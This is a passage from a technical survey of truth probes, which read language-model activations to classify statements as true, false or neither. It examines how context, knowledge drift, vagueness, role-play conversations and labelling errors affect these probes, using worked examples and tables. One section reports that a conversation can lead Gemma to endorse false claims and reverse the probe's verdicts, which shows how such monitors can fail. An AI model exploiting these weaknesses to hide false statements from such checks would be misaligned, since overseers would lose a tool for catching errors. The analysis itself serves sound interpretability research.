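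False statements that a model writes itself can be almost as plausible as true ones. Take two ten-token sentences that differ only in the last token, and suppose the model gives the true ending a probability of 0.4. If the false ending comes from a random table row and has a probability of 0.0001, the false sentence's perplexity is (0.4/0.0001)^(1/10) ≈ 2.3 times that of the true one. If the model chose the false ending itself with a probability of 0.3, the ratio is only 1.03. Both sentences in the second pair are highly plausible, so their likelihood gives almost no information about which is true.

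| | False statements much less likely than true ones | False statements about as likely as true ones |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar wording** | Ordinary template statements: easy | A model's own errors: hard |
| **Unfamiliar wording** | Template statements with typos: harder | Not tested in these studies |

Probe performance also depends on what the model has learned. Haller and colleagues found higher AUCs on questions the model answered correctly than on the full set. A collection of a model's own errors contains questions it sometimes gets wrong, and familiar wording can't make up for a fact the model has learned poorly.

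Familiarity also doesn't fully explain their results. Translation into French and Spanish lowered AUC sharply without a measurable rise in perplexity, although translation errors could account for some of that drop. Negation changed neither AUC nor perplexity, which suggests that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found came from how the probes were trained, not from missing information in the activations. The probes were also more robust to alterations on some high-perplexity subjects, such as electrical engineering, than on more familiar ones, such as American history.

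It is unclear whether typos and odd word order weaken the truth signal, the plausibility signal, or both, because probes can use both signals on Azaria and Mitchell's data. Making the same alterations to Servedio and colleagues' perplexity-matched statements would help separate the two effects. If AUC fell just as steeply on those statements, where plausibility offers little help, the loss would have to come mainly from the truth signal.

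## What if a statement's truth depends on its context?

"It is raining" can be true in London and false in Lima at the same moment, so nobody can label it without knowing where and when someone used it. When such details are missing, an annotator's label and a probe's score may rest on different assumptions, and the disagreement then counts as an error by the probe. The surrounding text can also change a probe's score without affecting whether the statement is true.

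### Sentences and claims

A sentence is a string of words. A claim is what someone asserts by using the sentence on a particular occasion. The sentence and its context determine the claim, and the facts determine whether the claim is true:

claim = m(s, c), and truth = v(claim, w).

Here s is the sentence, c is its context (including the speaker, time, place and earlier text), and w is the world in which the claim has to hold, normally the real one. "The city of Paris is in France" expresses the same claim in almost every context, so experimenters can treat its truth as a property of the sentence alone.

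In free text, a sentence often leaves out a time or place, as in "Unemployment is rising". It may also contain a word such as "this" or "he" that refers to something in an earlier sentence. In both cases, a reader who sees only the sentence can't tell which claim it makes.

When a sentence has a fictional or assumed setting, its claim is clear but the world w in which to judge it is not. Azaria and Mitchell list "Harry Potter is fictional" among their short test sentences. It is true in the real world and false within the novels. SAPLMA gave it a score of 0.93 and gave "Harry Potter is real" 0.002, so both verdicts matched the real-world labels. But real-world labels would mark nearly every sensible sentence in a discussion of the plot as false. Rewriting a sentence to stand alone can restore a missing date or name, but for fiction the experimenter must also decide which world the label is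 about.

Even benchmark questions often depend on context. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) cites an analysis of TruthfulQA that classed 529 of the 817 questions (65%) as dependent on time or context and the rest as universal. One of the 529 asks what it is illegal to do to a flag in the US. It names the country and leaves out only the date, and the law may not change for decades. The 65% figure therefore overstates how many questions lack a clear answer.

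### An hour of sunshine in Lima

OPT wrote the sentence "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day." The three judges rated it false, but Azaria and Mitchell say it is true in winter. Long-run averages for the city show that the sentence is false for the year as a whole but true for winter.

| Month | Hours of sunshine in the month | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| January | 179.1 | 5.8 |
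| February | 169.0 | 6.0 |
| March | 139.2 | 4.5 |
| April | 184.0 | 6.1 |
| May | 116.4 | 3.8 |
| June | 50.6 | 1.7 |
| July | 28.6 | 0.9 |
| August | 32.3 | 1.0 |
| September | 37.3 | 1.2 |
| October | 65.3 | 2.1 |
| November | 89.0 | 3.0 |
| December | 139.2 | 4.5 |
| Whole year | 1,230.0 | 3.4 |

If the sentence is about the whole year, it is false, because the average is 3.4 hours. It is true of July and August, and of September if you round to the nearest hour. It is also true of winter as a whole, because June to August averages 1.2 hours, but it is not true of June alone.

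Without a stated season, most people would take the sentence to be about the whole year, so the judges' label is reasonable. However, OPT was continuing another sentence, which may have mentioned a season. Azaria and Mitchell do not give that earlier sentence or say whether the judges saw it. If it was about winter, OPT wrote something true and the label is wrong. The probe could not have used the earlier sentence, because Azaria and Mitchell recorded the activations for each sentence separately.

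### Facts that change after training

A missing date matters most when the fact has changed since the model's training. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, treat such a fact as a function of time. For the governor of Pennsylvania, the function returns whoever held the office on the date in question. Writing a(φ, t) for the correct answer about fact φ at time t, they say that a fact has drifted for a model if

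a(φ, end of the model's training data) ≠ a(φ, now).

The statement "The governor of Pennsylvania is Tom Wolf" was true when Llama 2's training data ended in September 2022 and became false when Josh Shapiro replaced him in January 2023. An annotator who checks it today will label it false, but a probe that reads Llama 2's activations may well classify it as true, because that is what the model learned.

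Models seem to assume a date near the end of their training data. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, estimated the year each model assumes both from its choice of verb tense and by asking it directly. For models trained to follow instructions, both estimates fell within a year of the end of the data used in that training. But the two tasks relied on different internal mechanisms, and changes that easily shifted the stated year had much less effect on the year implied by verb tense. Adding today's date to a prompt may therefore not change how the model interprets "is".

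A probe may also receive different inputs for facts that change, such as who is president, than for facts that don't. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) found consistent differences between the two kinds of fact in six models' confidence and internal representations. A probe trained on the locations of cities has no changeable facts in its training data.

Elbadry and colleagues tested whether existing detectors can identify drift by checking whether their scores separated facts that had changed since a model's training from facts that hadn't. They asked six models 3,511 dated questions about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners. SAPLMA had an average AUC of 0.53. CCS, a probe trained without labels to give a statement and its negation opposite verdicts, scored 0.54. A linear probe trained on the drift labels reached 0.89.

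They conclude that probes for correctness are blind to drift, but even a perfect truth detector would do badly on this test. Llama 2 gave 1,219 wrong answers about drifted facts. It also got most of the others wrong, with only 279 correct answers out of 2,020. A detector that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would rank 14% of the pairs correctly and tie on the rest, so

AUC = 0.14 + 0.86/2 = 0.57.

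These counts cover all the years in the questions, while the test used only years after training, so the exact ceiling may differ. Still, a score of 0.53 shows only that SAPLMA can't distinguish outdated answers from other errors, which is little evidence about whether it can judge dated statements.

It is also unclear what the drift probe detects, since a model can't have learned of a change that happened after its training. The probe may respond to how often that kind of fact changes. Football clubs, for example, replace their coaches more often than companies change owners. Elbadry and colleagues argue against this by giving pairs of models identical questions about facts that changed after the older model's training data ended but before the newer model's did. The drift score was higher for the older model in at least 97% of comparisons. But each model had its own probe, trained on its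 own drift labels, so each probe could have learned which years count as recent for its model.

A more direct test of dated statements uses the models' output probabilities instead of probes. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) tested whether a model assigns a fact a higher probability when the text before it gives a date when the fact was true than when it gives a date when the fact was false. The five best of 18 models did so 72% to 83% of the time, so a date in the text helps these models interpret a claim, but not reliably.

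### Activations in a passage and alone

Suppose a model writes "Lima is the capital of Peru. It has about ten million people." An annotator who reads both sentences can check the second. If the experimenter gives the model only the second sentence, the activations contain nothing about Lima. The probe still returns a score, but the score can't reflect whether the claim about Lima is true.

Statements whose truth depends on context push a probe's accuracy towards chance. If they make up a fifth of a balanced test, and the probe has 84% accuracy on the rest, overall accuracy is about 0.8 × 84% + 0.2 × 50% = 77%. The test causes this 7-point drop, so a better probe could not recover it.

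The opposite mismatch can also occur when the model reads the whole passage, because the activations at the last token depend on all of it. If the passage mentions July, the probe may correctly classify the Lima sunshine sentence as true while an annotator who sees only the sentence marks it false. A fair comparison requires giving the annotator and the model the same text.

Even when the text is matched, context can affect a probe. Azaria and Mitchell warn that activations in a longer response may reflect earlier statements, both correct and incorrect, as well as the latest one. A preceding passage can also change the direction that separates true from false. *How Context Shapes Truth* tested this by having four models support or refute the same statement with and without a relevant passage. For each condition, it computed a direction from the difference between the activations for the true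 and false responses. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in early layers and closest in the middle ones, but never identical. A probe fitted to isolated statements may therefore be slightly misaligned on statements in a passage, even at its best layer.

Passages that contradicted what the model had learned had the largest effect. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they turned the direction 13 to 22 degrees further than irrelevant text did. But with company descriptions from a legal benchmark, irrelevant text turned it 3 to 11 degrees further than the relevant passage did. These angles may not measure changes in truth alone, because the directions also include the difference between an instruction to support a statement and one to refute it.

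### Does irrelevant text move the score?

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested how probes respond to relevant, meaningless and unrelated premises. One of its two datasets describes pictures that the model can't see. In one prompt, the premise is that "Four children are playing in some water" correctly describes a picture, and the hypothesis is that "The children are wet" does too. The other dataset uses school science questions, with facts as premises and a proposed answer as the hypothesis. In both, some hypotheses follow from their premises and others contradict them.

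They fitted several kinds of probe, including logistic regression and difference-of-means, to activations at the word "correct" or "incorrect". Some probes trained on hypotheses alone and others on hypotheses with their premises. To score a hypothesis, they compared the probe's output p⁺ when the prompt called it correct with the output p⁻ when the prompt called it incorrect:

p = ½ (1 + p⁺ − p⁻).

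The premise effect, PE, is the change in p when the relevant premise comes first. Suppose a hypothesis scores 0.50 alone and 0.80 after its premise, so PE is 0.30. The four consistency errors measure other changes as multiples of PE:

| Error | What it measures | Made-up scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Change from the score alone when the premise is random characters | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.4 |
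| E2 | Change from the score alone when the premise is unrelated | 0.50 to 0.35 | 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5 |
| E3 | Change from the score alone when the prompt calls the premise incorrect, counted only if it goes the same way as PE | 0.50 to 0.59 | 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.3 |
| E4 | Difference between calling the premise correct and calling it incorrect | 0.80 to 0.59 | 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.7 |

E1 and E2 should be zero, because neither random characters nor an unrelated sentence can make a hypothesis true. E3 and E4 rest on opposite assumptions about how a model treats the prompt. If the model treats the prompt as true, a prompt that rejects a supporting premise should not make the hypothesis more likely, and E3 counts any such increase as an error. If the model judges the premise independently of the prompt, it should make no difference whether the prompt affirms or rejects the premise, and E4 counts any difference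 as an error. E3 and E4 always add up to at least 1, so no probe can score zero on both.

The table gives results for Llama 2 7B at each probe's most accurate layer.

| Data and probe | Premises in training? | Accuracy | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, logistic regression | No | 93% | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
| Science, logistic regression | Yes | 96% | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
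| Science, difference-of-means | No | 89% | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| Science, difference-of-means | Yes | 89% | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 1.26 |
| Pictures, logistic regression | No | 84% | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.77 | 1.10 |
| Pictures, logistic regression | Yes | 94% | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| Pictures, difference-of-means | No | 80% | 0.99 | 1.10 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Pictures, difference-of-means | Yes | 92% | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

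For most probes trained without premises, an unrelated or meaningless premise changed the score about as much as the real one did. Training with premises reduced the effect of these irrelevant premises to between half and three quarters of PE. Accuracy could still be high because E1 and E2 measure the size of a change, not its direction. If irrelevant text raises some scores and lowers others, the averages barely move, but individual verdicts become less reliable.

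The errors come only partly from the probes. When Schouten and colleagues calculated them from the model's own preference for "correct" over "incorrect", E1 was 0.96 and E2 was 0.90 on the science questions. Part of the effect may come from the format, since even an unrelated premise adds another line ending in "is correct".

On the picture data, probes trained with premises had high E3 and low E4, so it made little difference whether the prompt called the description correct or incorrect. The probes gave "The children are wet" a higher probability either way. The model isn't given the picture, so it has no independent basis for overriding the prompt. The probes seem to respond to the premise's content, but mostly not to whether the prompt rejects it.

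Some of the context sensitivity reflects reasoning, though. When Schouten and colleagues changed Llama 2 13B's activations at the premises to make the premises look less true, the scores of hypotheses that followed from those premises fell by up to about ten percentage points.

### Verdicts that reverse during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that a conversation can reverse a probe's verdicts. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with both possible answers and fitted a logistic regression to its activations at "Yes" or "No". Their measure is a margin:

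margin = Σ [ score(right answer) − score(wrong answer) ],

summed over the questions. A negative margin means that the wrong answers score higher overall.

Lampinen and colleagues first told the model it was "opposite day", then gave it two examples of deliberately wrong answers. After these three exchanges, the margin for basic science questions was negative. The probe might have learned which reply the model was supposed to give instead of which reply was true. They therefore added opposite-day examples with factual labels to the training set and used the new probe in the remaining experiments.

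The new probe still reversed on other conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In another, it endorses the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. By the end, the margin was negative for questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?", but roughly unchanged for general science questions. Gemma's answers changed similarly. Its accuracy fell from 78% to zero on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

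Scripts from other models had similar effects, so the model did not need to have written the conversation itself. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the verdicts switched back and forth as the speaker changed. But after the model told a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the verdicts hardly changed. The reversals were weaker in the 12B version of Gemma and largely absent in the 4B version. The consciousness labels are open to dispute, so the chakra conversation is the stronger evidence, but it is only one conversation.

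Role-play does not always have this effect. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* studied 15 historical characters, ten of them real people such as Darwin. The main test statements were false claims that each character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". The experimenters compared these with other false claims, on the same topics, that the character would have rejected. They scaled the probe's output so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

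After Llama 3.3 70B was trained on 300 answers in character, the period beliefs scored 0.43, up only 0.05 from about 0.38. That starting score was already well above the average for false statements, perhaps because the period beliefs are unusually plausible. True statements that the character would also have accepted scored 0.86. The model spoke convincingly in character, but when challenged, it defended the false beliefs only 14% of the time.

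A more intensive method, which trains the model on a written description of the character's outlook and on self-descriptions in character, had a larger effect. The experimenters report that probe scores rose by 0.12, and the model defended the false beliefs 62% of the time. By comparison, probe scores for false statements about historical atrocities rose by 0.28 in a model trained on harmful medical advice. The ordinary role-playing models were somewhat more likely to defend statements with higher probe scores, but the correlation was weak (0.21).

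### A faulty probe or a different kind of truth?

One interpretation of these reversals is that the probe has failed. It should report whether a statement is true in the real world, and no conversation about chakras changes that. The other is that the probe correctly tracks what counts as true within the conversation, much as a reader accepts that Harry Potter is a wizard while discussing the novels. The two interpretations imply different labels:

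| Text added before a statement | Does its real-world truth change? | Does its truth within the conversation change? |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated sentence | No | No |
| A date or place that the statement left out | It becomes clear | It becomes clear |
| A role-play whose character believes the opposite | No | It can |

Schouten and colleagues' results for unrelated premises are errors on either interpretation. Lampinen and colleagues, whose results are more ambiguous, favour the explanation that the model's activations adapt to the role it is playing. This would explain why the verdicts alternate in the argument and why unrelated facts stay stable. It also fits the weak effect of the stories, because a question asked after a story ends is normally about the real world.

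The results for historical characters are harder to explain. If probes generally tracked truth within a role, Darwin's beliefs should have moved most of the way to the true side. The experiments differ in several ways, any of which could explain the different results. Lampinen and colleagues probed the answer that the model had supposedly just given, often after a long conversation, while the historical study probed plain statements in the user's turn. But the historical study found similar results with statements in the model's own turn, so the choice of turn probably isn't the main reason. Von Klinski and colleagues' test with Nora's private beliefs also gave opposite results for different models and probes, so a general answer seems unlikely.

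A probe meant to catch factual errors fails if its verdicts reverse, whatever the cause, and the reversal comes just when the model has started to produce false statements. But a reversal does not show that the model no longer represents the real-world answer. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a probe recovered the truth once its training included labelled examples in which the truth and the prescribed answer conflicted. The truth and the prescribed answer also conflicted in Lampinen and colleagues' opposite-day examples, yet their probe still reversed in the conversation about chakras. Training on one kind of conflict may therefore not make a probe reliable on another.

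## What if a statement is vague or has more than one meaning?

We can tell whether "It is raining" is true once we know the date and place, but no amount of context settles whether Cusco, a Peruvian city of about 430,000 people, is a large city. Language models write many vague sentences like the second one, because words such as "large", "often" and "famous" are hard to avoid. Most truth probes can only label these sentences true or false. One newer probe can also label a statement "neither", and it correctly identifies nearly all the test statements in that category. But those statements are about invented towns, drugs and words, so they don't test how the probe handles vagueness.

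### Five reasons a label can be unclear

| Problem | Sentence a model might write | Why the label is unclear | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | "Cusco is a large city." | "Large" has borderline cases | An agreed cut-off, such as 500,000 people |
| Ambiguity | "Lima is in the United States." | True of Lima, Ohio, but false of Lima, Peru | Surrounding text that shows which Lima it is |
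| Loose number | "Mount Everest is 8,800 metres high." | True to the nearest hundred metres, false to the nearest metre | An agreed margin of error |
| Opinion | "Lima has the best food in South America." | People's tastes differ | Nothing, unless someone rewrites it as a factual claim |
| Lack of evidence | "Genghis Khan's tomb is on the mountain Burkhan Khaldun." | Nobody has found the tomb | Finding the tomb |

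Vagueness and lack of evidence are easy to confuse because an annotator may answer "I can't tell" in both cases. More facts would help with the tomb but not with Cusco, because someone could know the city's exact population and still not know whether to call it large.

Approximate numbers are the easiest to handle. One reasonable rule is to accept a number if the true value is within half a unit of the last digit the writer seems to have meant. For "8,800 metres", that digit is in the hundreds, so the margin is 50 metres. Everest is 8,849 metres high, so the sentence just passes. Judging OPT's sentence about Lima's sunshine requires a rule like this and also knowing which season it refers to.

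### "Brink is a river"

The other sentence that Azaria and Mitchell picked out as unclear was "Brink is a river", since "brink" can mean a river bank. This ambiguity casts doubt on the judges' label of "false" only if one of the readings would make the sentence true.

| Reading | Claim | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Brink" is a name | There is a river called Brink | False, if no river has that name |
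| "Brink" is an ordinary noun with its article missing | A brink is a river | False, because a brink is an edge |
| "Brink" means a river bank | A river bank is a river | False, because a bank is at most part of a river |
| The sentence only loosely links the two words | A brink is something a river can have | True |
| The sentence is about a story | A river in the story is called Brink | True within the story, if the story has such a river |

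The first three readings are literal, and the sentence is false on all of them. It is true only if a reader weakens the claim or treats it as fiction. The judges' label therefore looks sound, even though the sentence is odd. Multiple readings are a problem for a label only when some are true and others false, as with "Lima is in the United States".

The first reading is still somewhat uncertain, because a small stream called Brink could exist somewhere and three people searching the web could miss it. But that uncertainty comes from a lack of evidence, not from the second meaning of "brink".

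### How philosophers treat borderline cases

If a large city loses one resident, it seems it must still be large. But repeating that step enough times leads to the conclusion that a city with no residents is large. Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong, and the main accounts imply different labels for a borderline statement.

One account, epistemicism, holds that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover. Timothy Williamson is its best-known defender. On this view, a city becomes large at an exact population, so "Cusco is a large city" is either true or false. An annotator can't know which, so they should label it "unknown".

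In supervaluationism, which Kit Fine developed in the 1970s, whether a vague statement is true depends on all the acceptable ways of making it precise. Suppose "large city" can acceptably mean a city with a population above any cut-off between 100,000 and 1 million. Lima, with about ten million people, is above every cut-off, so the statement that Lima is a large city is true. A village of 500 is below every cut-off, so the statement about the village is false. Cusco is above some cut-offs and below others, so the statement about Cusco is neither true nor false.

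In degree theories, a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. If the degree to which a city is large rises evenly from 0 at 100,000 people to 1 at 1 million, then "Cusco is a large city" is true to degree (430,000 − 100,000) / 900,000 ≈ 0.37, where 430,000 is Cusco's population.

The accounts also differ on compound sentences. "Cusco is a large city or it isn't" is true on the first two accounts, because one half or the other is true wherever the boundary lies. In the usual degree theory, an "or" sentence is as true as its truer half. The halves here are true to degrees 0.37 and 0.63, so the whole sentence is true only to degree 0.63.

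| Account | "Cusco is a large city" | Label it implies | Use in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden sharp boundary | True or false, but nobody can know which | Unknown | Leave the statement out |
| Truth on all acceptable sharpenings | Neither true nor false | Neither | Add a third category |
| Degrees of truth | Partly true | 0.37 | Compare the probe's score with the degree |

None of these accounts gives an annotator grounds for labeling the statement about Cusco "true" or "false", so forcing a choice between the two is a mistake whichever account is right. Adding a third label for borderline cases doesn't completely solve the problem. No obvious population separates clearly large cities from borderline ones, so annotators now have to place two fuzzy boundaries instead of one. They will probably still disagree about some statements, though not the same ones as before.

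### What a score near 0.5 can mean

A two-way probe such as SAPLMA or logistic regression always returns a score, even when the activations come from a question or an opinion. Azaria and Mitchell required every training statement to have a clear label and to rest on information in the model's training text. That is sensible for training, but it means the labels don't determine how the probe should score an unclear statement.

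Unclear statements might not score about 0.5, and even if they did, the score would be hard to interpret. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe is bad at separating true from false. A lack of clarity in the statement would be a third possible explanation.

A score near 0.5 can come from a weak probe, an uncertain model or a vague sentence, and some simple checks can help tell these apart. A probe whose weights are all zero gives σ(0) = 0.5 for everything, so a weak probe will also score "Paris is in France" near 0.5. If the model is uncertain about an obscure town, putting the relevant fact in the prompt should change the score. With "Cusco is a large city", adding the population should help much less, and people who have all the facts will still disagree. These checks aren't conclusive, because all three causes can be present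 at once.

A probe's score may not be a probability. If the scores were calibrated, 70% of the statements that scored 0.7 would be true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad note that passing a score through the sigmoid function σ doesn't calibrate it.

### A probe with three verdicts

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define their three verdicts by how much support a statement has in what the model has learned. A statement φ is true for the model if the support for φ reaches a threshold, and false if the support for its negation reaches a threshold. If both fall short, it is neither:

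P(φ | K) < ζ and P(not φ | K) < ξ.

Here K is what the model has learned, and ζ and ξ are the thresholds. This differs from an ordinary two-way probe, where low support for a statement counts as high support for its negation.

To get statements with no evidence for or against them, the researchers invented names. A program learned which letters tend to follow one another in real names and generated new ones. The researchers then checked these against databases and web searches. Examples include "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" and "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia". The full collection has 22,655 statements about cities, drugs and word meanings, including 6,252 "neither" statements. About half of all the statements contain "not".

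The probe, called sAwMIL, works as follows.

1. **Find the informative tokens.** Training starts with the activations at every token, but each label applies to a whole statement. For a classifier that detects truth, the method assumes that a true statement has at least one token carrying the signal and that other statements have none. If one token in ten counts as +1 and the rest as −1, the average is −0.8, so the first classifier only has to bring the average of a ten-token true statement up to about −0.8.
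2. **Relabel the tokens.** That classifier scores every token in the true statements. A token keeps a positive label only if its score is among the highest and it belongs to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". All other tokens become negative.
3. **Train three classifiers.** A new linear classifier learns from the relabelled tokens. The same procedure then produces one classifier for "false" against everything else and one for "neither" against everything else.
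4. **Combine their scores.** After rescaling, the three scores z become probabilities through pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ). Scores of 2 for true, 0 for false and 1 for neither give probabilities of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24.
5. **Decide which labels to keep.** The last step, conformal prediction, compares the new statement with labelled statements that the experimenters held back from training.

For each possible label y, the last step computes how badly the label fits:

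misfit = ½ [ 1 − (p of label y − highest p among the other labels) ].

In the example, the misfit is 0.29 for "true", 0.71 for "neither" and 0.79 for "false". Suppose 299 of 999 held-back statements have a misfit of at least 0.29 with their own correct labels. The label "true" then gets a value of (1 + 299) / (1 + 999) = 0.30. The probe keeps every label whose value is above 0.10. If 39 held-back statements reach 0.71 and 19 reach 0.79, "neither" gets 0.04 and "false" gets 0.02, so the probe outputs "true". If 149 statements reached 0.71, "neither" would get 0.15 and the probe would keep it too. The probe gives no verdict when it keeps two or more labels, or none.

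The set of labels it keeps contains the correct one at least 90% of the time on average. This guarantee requires the new statements to come from the same kind of source as the held-back ones. It would not cover vague sentences from a model's essay if the held-back statements were all about cities and drugs.

"Neither" is a classification, while "no verdict" means the classification is uncertain. A single score near 0.5 can't distinguish between them.

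### Results over 16 models

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested the probe on 16 open models with about 3 to 15 billion parameters. Across all models and topics, it classified 94% to 100% of the invented statements as "neither". They compared it with a difference-of-means probe trained only on true and false statements. This two-way probe answered "neither" when conformal prediction did not leave exactly one label. The table shows both probes' results on city statements, using the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

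| Probe | Statements | Classified true | Classified false | Classified neither | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way | True | 89% | 9% | 2% | – |
| Two-way | False | 5% | 93% | 2% | – |
| Two-way | Invented | 79% | 19% | 2% | – |
| Three-way | True | 85% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Three-way | False | 2% | 87% | 0% | 11% |
| Three-way | Invented | 0% | 0% | 98% | 2% |

The two-way probe did well on statements about real cities, but it also classified 98% of statements about invented cities as true or false, mostly as true. On the base version of the same model, it classified 66% of these statements as false and 7% as true. So statements with no clear label don't reliably fall in the middle of a two-way probe's range, and the side they fall on can change with the model.

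The three-way probe had an advantage because its training data included invented statements. Asking the models directly gave mixed results. The chat version of Qwen2.5 14B answered "neither" for 71% of the invented-city statements, while the base version of Llama 3.2 3B never did.

A harder test is to train on one topic and test on another. The next table gives Matthews correlation coefficients averaged over the models, where 1 is perfect classification and 0 is guessing. The averages include the statements on which the probe would have given no verdict.

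| Trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on drugs | Tested on word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Drugs | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Word meanings | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also trained a simpler three-way classifier that used only the last token. On new topics, it averaged 0.61 after training on cities, 0.74 after drugs and 0.77 after word meanings. With every statement included, sAwMIL averaged 0.63, 0.76 and 0.81, a lead of 0.02 to 0.04. The figures they report for sAwMIL are higher (0.82, 0.88 and 0.86) because they leave out the statements it did not classify, whereas the simpler classifier had to classify every statement. Most of the improvement over two-way probes on these statements seems to come from having a third class to learn.

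Choosing tokens matters much more when the probe is given a whole sentence with no marker for where the claim is complete, which is closer to the situation with model-written text. In that setting, the last-token classifier's averages fell to between 0.24 and 0.40, while sAwMIL's barely changed. But training sAwMIL requires someone to mark which words complete each claim, which is easy for a template but takes a lot of work for free prose.

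The classifiers also learned directions for truth and falsehood that weren't exact opposites. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad take this as evidence that models do not represent the two along a single line. If they are right, a score near the midpoint of a two-way probe's scale is a poor indication that a statement is neither true nor false.

### Does it matter whether a "neither" statement is familiar?

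A statement can be false in the real world but familiar to a model. "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" comes from a popular cartoon, so a model has probably learned it from many pages. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compares fictional statements like this with invented ones in 21 models.

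They measured the effect of treating these "neither" statements as true. In one experiment, they put 100 of them in front of a question that asked whether a real, true statement was true, false or neither. They then calculated

retraction rate = (true statements accepted before but not after) / (true statements accepted before).

This therefore measures how stable the model's verdicts are on true statements, but not on the "neither" statements. The table gives median retraction rates for two of the three topics.

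| Statements placed before the question | Cities | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with spelling patterns from real statements | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, with spelling patterns from fiction | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, and true within their story | 17% | 29% |

Unfamiliar statements had a worse effect than familiar ones, though the difference was smaller for drugs. Dies and colleagues also counted "neither" as a retraction, so a retraction doesn't always mean that the model started calling a true statement false. After 100 sentences of nonsense, "neither" may just have been the most likely continuation.

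In the other experiment, Dies and colleagues retrained the sAwMIL probe with the chosen "neither" statements labelled true. Retraction rates stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for drugs and 8% for word meanings. These low rates show that a probe can put an extra group on the "true" side without losing many real truths. They don't show that a model's activations are more stable than its answers, because retraining changes only the probe and leaves the activations for the test statements the same. The added text changes what the model reads, and the retraining results don't show how the activations would change after 100 nonsense sentences.

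### Invented statements and unclear wording

"Cusco is a large city" is vague because of the word "large", even though the model has plenty of information about Cusco. "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" is clearly worded, but its place names are invented and unfamiliar. A classifier could separate statements like this from ordinary ones just by detecting the strange names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad deliberately limited their true and false statements to simple ones whose truth doesn't depend on context. They acknowledge that someone still has to check whether the invented statements are a good substitute for unknown, ambiguous or context-dependent facts.

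The "neither" label for invented things is also debatable. A fact-checker would probably call the sentence about Staakess false, because no such city exists. If a model wrote it in an answer about geography, a user would want a warning, and "neither" could easily sound too mild.

Some ambiguous statements did get into the data, labeled "true". Marks and Tegmark had dropped cities that shared a name, but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad paired each such name with every country that has a city of that name, so a statement placing Lima in the United States counts as true. In effect, a statement is labeled true if at least one reading of it is true. Applying the supervaluationist test to readings would give "neither", since the statement is true on one reading and false on the other.

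A follow-up analysis of these "true" statements is the closest either study comes to testing unclear wording. Dies and colleagues grouped the retracted statements by their activations, had Claude Sonnet 4 suggest what the statements in each group had in common, and reviewed the suggestions by hand. Ambiguous names such as Lima appeared as a theme in 10 of the 21 models, and borderline relationships in 12. Their example of a borderline relationship, "A violin is a string", seems more like ambiguity, because a violin belongs to an orchestra's strings but is not a piece of cord.

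Rare words were a more common theme, appearing in 15 models. The analysis also doesn't compare retraction rates for ambiguous and clear statements, so it gives a reason to investigate ambiguity but can't show that ambiguity made a retraction more likely.

Testing vagueness directly would be fairly easy. An experimenter could give the model the statement "X is a large city" for well-known places with populations from a few thousand to ten million. If the "neither" classifier responds to borderline cases, its score should be highest for medium-sized places and low for the smallest and largest. If it mainly detects unfamiliar names, its score should stay low for all of them, including Cusco.

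## How far do labelling errors distort the score?

A probe's score is the share of labels it matches, so wrong labels distort it. Labelling errors unrelated to the probe's errors pull the score towards chance. If one label in ten is wrong in this way, a probe that is 90% accurate scores 82%. If the annotators and the probe make the same mistakes, the score can rise. Unrelated errors could explain part of the low accuracy in the 2023 test on OPT's sentences, but probably not all of it. Mistakes the annotators share with the probe are harder to rule out, because annotators who make the same mistake agree with each other.

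### Can annotators agree and still be wrong?

The three judges in the 2023 test agreed 97.82% of the time. Suppose each judge mislabelled a share q of the sentences at random. Two judges disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so 2q(1 − q) = 0.0218, and q is about 1.1%. The majority label is wrong only if at least two judges mislabel the same sentence, which happens with probability of about 3q², or 0.04%. Over 245 sentences, that gives 0.09 wrong labels on average.

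Random slips therefore can't have distorted the score much. If many of the labels are wrong, the judges must have made the same mistakes, perhaps because they found the same misleading web page or misread a sentence in the same way. Their agreement can't show whether this happened.

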